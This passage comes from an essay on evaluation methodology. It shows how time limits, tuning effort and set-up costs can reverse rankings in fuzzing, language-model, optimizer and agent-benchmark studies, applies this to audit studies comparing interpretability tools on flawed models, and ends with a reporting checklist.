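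A larger budget can also change which kind of task an agent does best on. When *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing data for other models, raised one agent's time limit from 45 to 180 minutes, the agent's average score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. Its score rose from 0.31 to 0.56 on the AutomationBench suite and from 0.18 to 0.62 on Terminal-Bench-Science, so its stronger suite became its weaker one. The budget could similarly change the results of an audit study that reports which flaws each tool is good at finding.

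### Time limits in fuzz testing

Researchers can study the same question with far more repetitions using fuzzers, running each one dozens of times on the same program. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) compared a widely used fuzzer, AFL, with a modified version called AFLFast in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*. They generally ran each fuzzer at least 30 times, for 24 hours each time, and counted the inputs that crashed the program.

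| Program tested | Hours | Median crashes with AFL | Median crashes with AFLFast |
|---|---|---|---|
| nm | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| nm | 24 | 14 | 8 |
| gif2png | 13 | 0 | Nearly 40 |
| gif2png | 24 | 39 | 51 |

On nm, both differences are statistically significant, so the ranking did reverse. On gif2png, AFLFast was far ahead at 13 hours, but the difference was no longer significant at 24 hours. Of the 32 fuzzing papers that Klees and colleagues reviewed, ten ended their trials at 24 hours and seven at five or six hours, mostly without giving a reason.

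The starting input mattered as much as the time limit. A fuzzer begins with a sample input and alters it repeatedly. When the sample was an empty file, AFLFast found 1,239 crashes in nm and AFL found 448. When it was a small valid program, they found 24 and 23 respectively. The equivalent in an audit is the set of prompts or transcripts each analyst starts with, which the experimenter should report along with the hours.

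Crashes are also an imperfect measure of success, because many inputs can trigger the same bug. In a third program, more than 57,000 supposedly distinct crashes came from nine bugs. Klees and colleagues acknowledge that if they had counted bugs, the rankings might have changed either less or more over time.

They recommend running fuzzers for at least 24 hours and plotting the results over time, since a long run also shows the results for any shorter limit. *SoK* (2024), a review of fuzzing studies, repeats this advice. In *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021), the order of several closely related fuzzers changed as the limit rose from one hour to 24, and limits under eight hours risked false conclusions. But no single limit suits every program. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) calculates how long a run must last for a chosen level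 of precision. Many fuzzers needed 24 hours on one program, and on another even 47 hours were too few.

### Tuning as part of the budget

Researchers can also reverse a ranking by changing how much they tune each method before the test. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three language model designs: the LSTM, the recurrent highway network and NAS, which came from an automated search over possible designs. The LSTM dates from 1997, and the two newer designs had overtaken it in published results. Melis and colleagues tuned all three with the same automated tool. The table shows their results on a standard text collection, measured in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

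| Design | Earlier published result | After tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All these models have between 24 and 28 million weights. The LSTM went from last place to first, and its lead over NAS is larger than the 1.0 that Melis and colleagues consider a reliable difference. The tuner tried about 1,500 combinations of settings for the best LSTM. Melis and colleagues suspect that the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it heavily, which they call nearly unavoidable when developing a new model. They also updated other parts of the models, so tuning may not explain the whole gain, and they can't rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM.

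#### What to tune

Giving both methods the same number of tuning attempts doesn't make a comparison fair if the researchers tune the wrong settings. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) showed this in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, which studied optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. Adam, a popular optimizer, can imitate an older one called momentum when its $\epsilon$ setting is large enough. A fully tuned Adam should therefore never do worse than momentum, but earlier studies had found that it did.

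Choi and colleagues first reproduced those results by tuning little more than the learning rate, as the earlier studies had done. When they also tuned $\epsilon$ and the other settings, the differences disappeared on one image task. On a second image task, Adam overtook momentum. On a language task, plain gradient descent dropped from first to last of the three. The best value of $\epsilon$ varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks, but most researchers had left it at its default.

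The number of attempts mattered less. Once Choi and colleagues had chosen good ranges to search, fewer than 20 attempts would often have been enough. On a small budget, though, a narrower range can work better. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) tuned one optimizer over a narrow range and over a broad range that contained it. With unlimited attempts, the broad range would do at least as well, but with any fixed number, either range may give the better result. The search method can matter too. *How much progress have we made in neural network training?* (2020) argues that picking settings at random penalises optimizers that are sensitive to their settings more than a practical search would.

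The argument about Adam and momentum also applies to audits. AuditBench's agents did worse with Petri transcripts than without them, although they could have ignored the transcripts. This suggests that the agents used their limited budget badly. Better instructions might remove the deficit even if the transcripts are of little use.

#### Three winners at three budgets

The clearest example of a ranking that changes with the tuning budget comes from Dodge and colleagues, who trained a sentiment classifier with three ways of representing words. The best of the three changed twice as the budget grew. GloVe gives each word a fixed list of numbers. The other two methods use ELMo, which takes the surrounding words into account with a language model that is either left frozen or fine-tuned for the task.

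| Total time for training and tuning | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | GloVe |
| About 6 hours to 1 day | Frozen ELMo |
| 10 days | Fine-tuned ELMo |

One training run took 27 minutes with GloVe and nearly two hours with frozen ELMo, so someone with two hours could try four settings with GloVe but only one with ELMo. An earlier paper concluded that freezing ELMo was better than fine-tuning it, but Dodge and colleagues found this to be true only for budgets between six hours and a day.

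### How a budget favours one side by accident

Researchers can introduce this kind of bias unintentionally, commonly by setting the cap from pilot runs of only one tool. In the invented example, a team that pilots the SAE would see its success rate climb to 0.73 by 24 hours and might choose 24 hours as the cap. A team that pilots probing would see 98% of its eventual successes arrive within eight hours and might choose eight hours. Each team would then find that the tool it piloted wins. Piloting both tools would reveal the problem.

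Leaving the baseline untuned has a similar effect. If better prompts raised the ceiling for probing from 50% to 65%, the SAE would overtake probing at about 17 hours instead of just under 12. If they raised the ceiling to 80%, the SAE would never overtake probing, and a study with untuned prompts would not show this.

Tuning a set-up for one model can also lower another's score. In *PaperBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2% with a simple harness that let them stop early. The researchers then removed that option and rewrote the prompts to encourage step-by-step work, after which o1 scored 24.4% and Claude 16.1%. The researchers conclude that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, so neither result alone shows which model is better at the task.

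Excluding preparation time matters most near the budget at which the ranking reverses. With an eight-hour budget, excluding the SAE's four hours of set-up raises its success rate from 0.31 to 0.51, narrowly above probing's, even though the SAE and the analysts are the same.

A task can also be so easy or so hard that every tool gets the same result. This favours the cheaper tool, since a buyer who sees equal success rates will choose on price. Very easy targets would therefore make an SAE look like a waste of money even if it is much better on difficult ones.

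### Checking whether the budget decided the winner

The most useful precaution is to fix the main budget before anyone sees results and to justify it by the needs of a particular user, such as a developer with two working days before a release. The researchers can then safely report results at several budgets, because they can't pick the most flattering one as their headline. If they have to change a choice partway through, they can publish both versions, as Choi and colleagues did when their first ranges of settings turned out to be poor.

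A study can report results at several budgets with few or no extra audits. *PaperBench* saved hourly copies of o1's work and graded some of them later. An audit study can do the same with interim reports, and add a few audits with a shorter limit set from the start.

The baseline should get as much development time as the tool got. Dodge and colleagues warn that even this can't guarantee fairness, because researchers already know from experience which settings work for a familiar method. Researchers have a lot of this experience with prompting. Experimenters can at least record what they already knew about each method when they started.

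If budgets remain unequal, a win for the method with the smaller budget is still evidence in its favor, as Dodge and colleagues point out, but a win for the method with the larger budget could be due to either the method or its budget.

Another check is to recompute the result with the upfront cost at zero, shared between audits, and charged in full to one audit. For the invented SAE with 120 hours of upfront work:

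| Upfront hours charged to each audit | Crossing | Result at 8 hours | Result at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | Probing leads | SAE leads |
| 12 (shared by ten audits) | 24 hours | Probing leads | Tie |
| 120 (one audit) | 132 hours | Probing leads | Probing leads |

Probing leads at eight hours however the experimenter treats the upfront work, but the SAE's lead at 24 hours depends on that choice, so a paper that reports that lead should say how many audits will share the SAE. The 132 hours should not be taken literally, because an analyst with that much time would probably stop chatting with the model and build something better.

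Finally, the researchers should state the range of budgets over which their verdict holds. This range is narrower than the curves suggest, because the data can't separate the tools near the crossing. Suppose a study has 24 audits of flawed models per tool, as in the human study proposed earlier, and its results follow the invented curves exactly, with no extra preparation counted against the budget. The 95% interval for the difference between the tools would lie entirely on probing's side for budgets between about 1 and 6.5 hours, and entirely on the SAE's side only from about 29 hours. With 98 audits per tool, the undecided range around the crossing would shrink to between about 9 and 17 hours.

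The eight-hour result would therefore be inconclusive in the smaller study, even though probing leads by 0.18. If the user has several days per audit, running the audits for longer would help more than adding analysts. For a user with exactly 12 hours, no practical number of audits would show which tool is better, so the choice could reasonably depend on price.

### A reporting checklist

Readers can repeat these checks only if a paper contains the necessary figures. Dodge and colleagues examined 50 language-technology papers from 2018 and found that 14% reported running times, 10% the number of settings tried and 8% the ranges searched. A comparison of interpretability tools should report:

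- the main budget per audit, its unit, when the researchers chose it and which user it represents
- whether preparation, training for analysts, waiting time and work done by tools counted towards it
- the hours and compute spent developing and tuning every method, including the baseline, with the settings tried
- the prompts, data and finished tools that each side had at the start
- how much of the budget each audit used, and why unsuccessful audits stopped
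- success-by-budget curves with intervals, for every tool
- results with upfront costs at zero, shared and in full, with the assumed number of audits
- the budgets at which each tool leads, and those at which the data can't separate them
- any change to the rules after the first audit, with the results under the original rules
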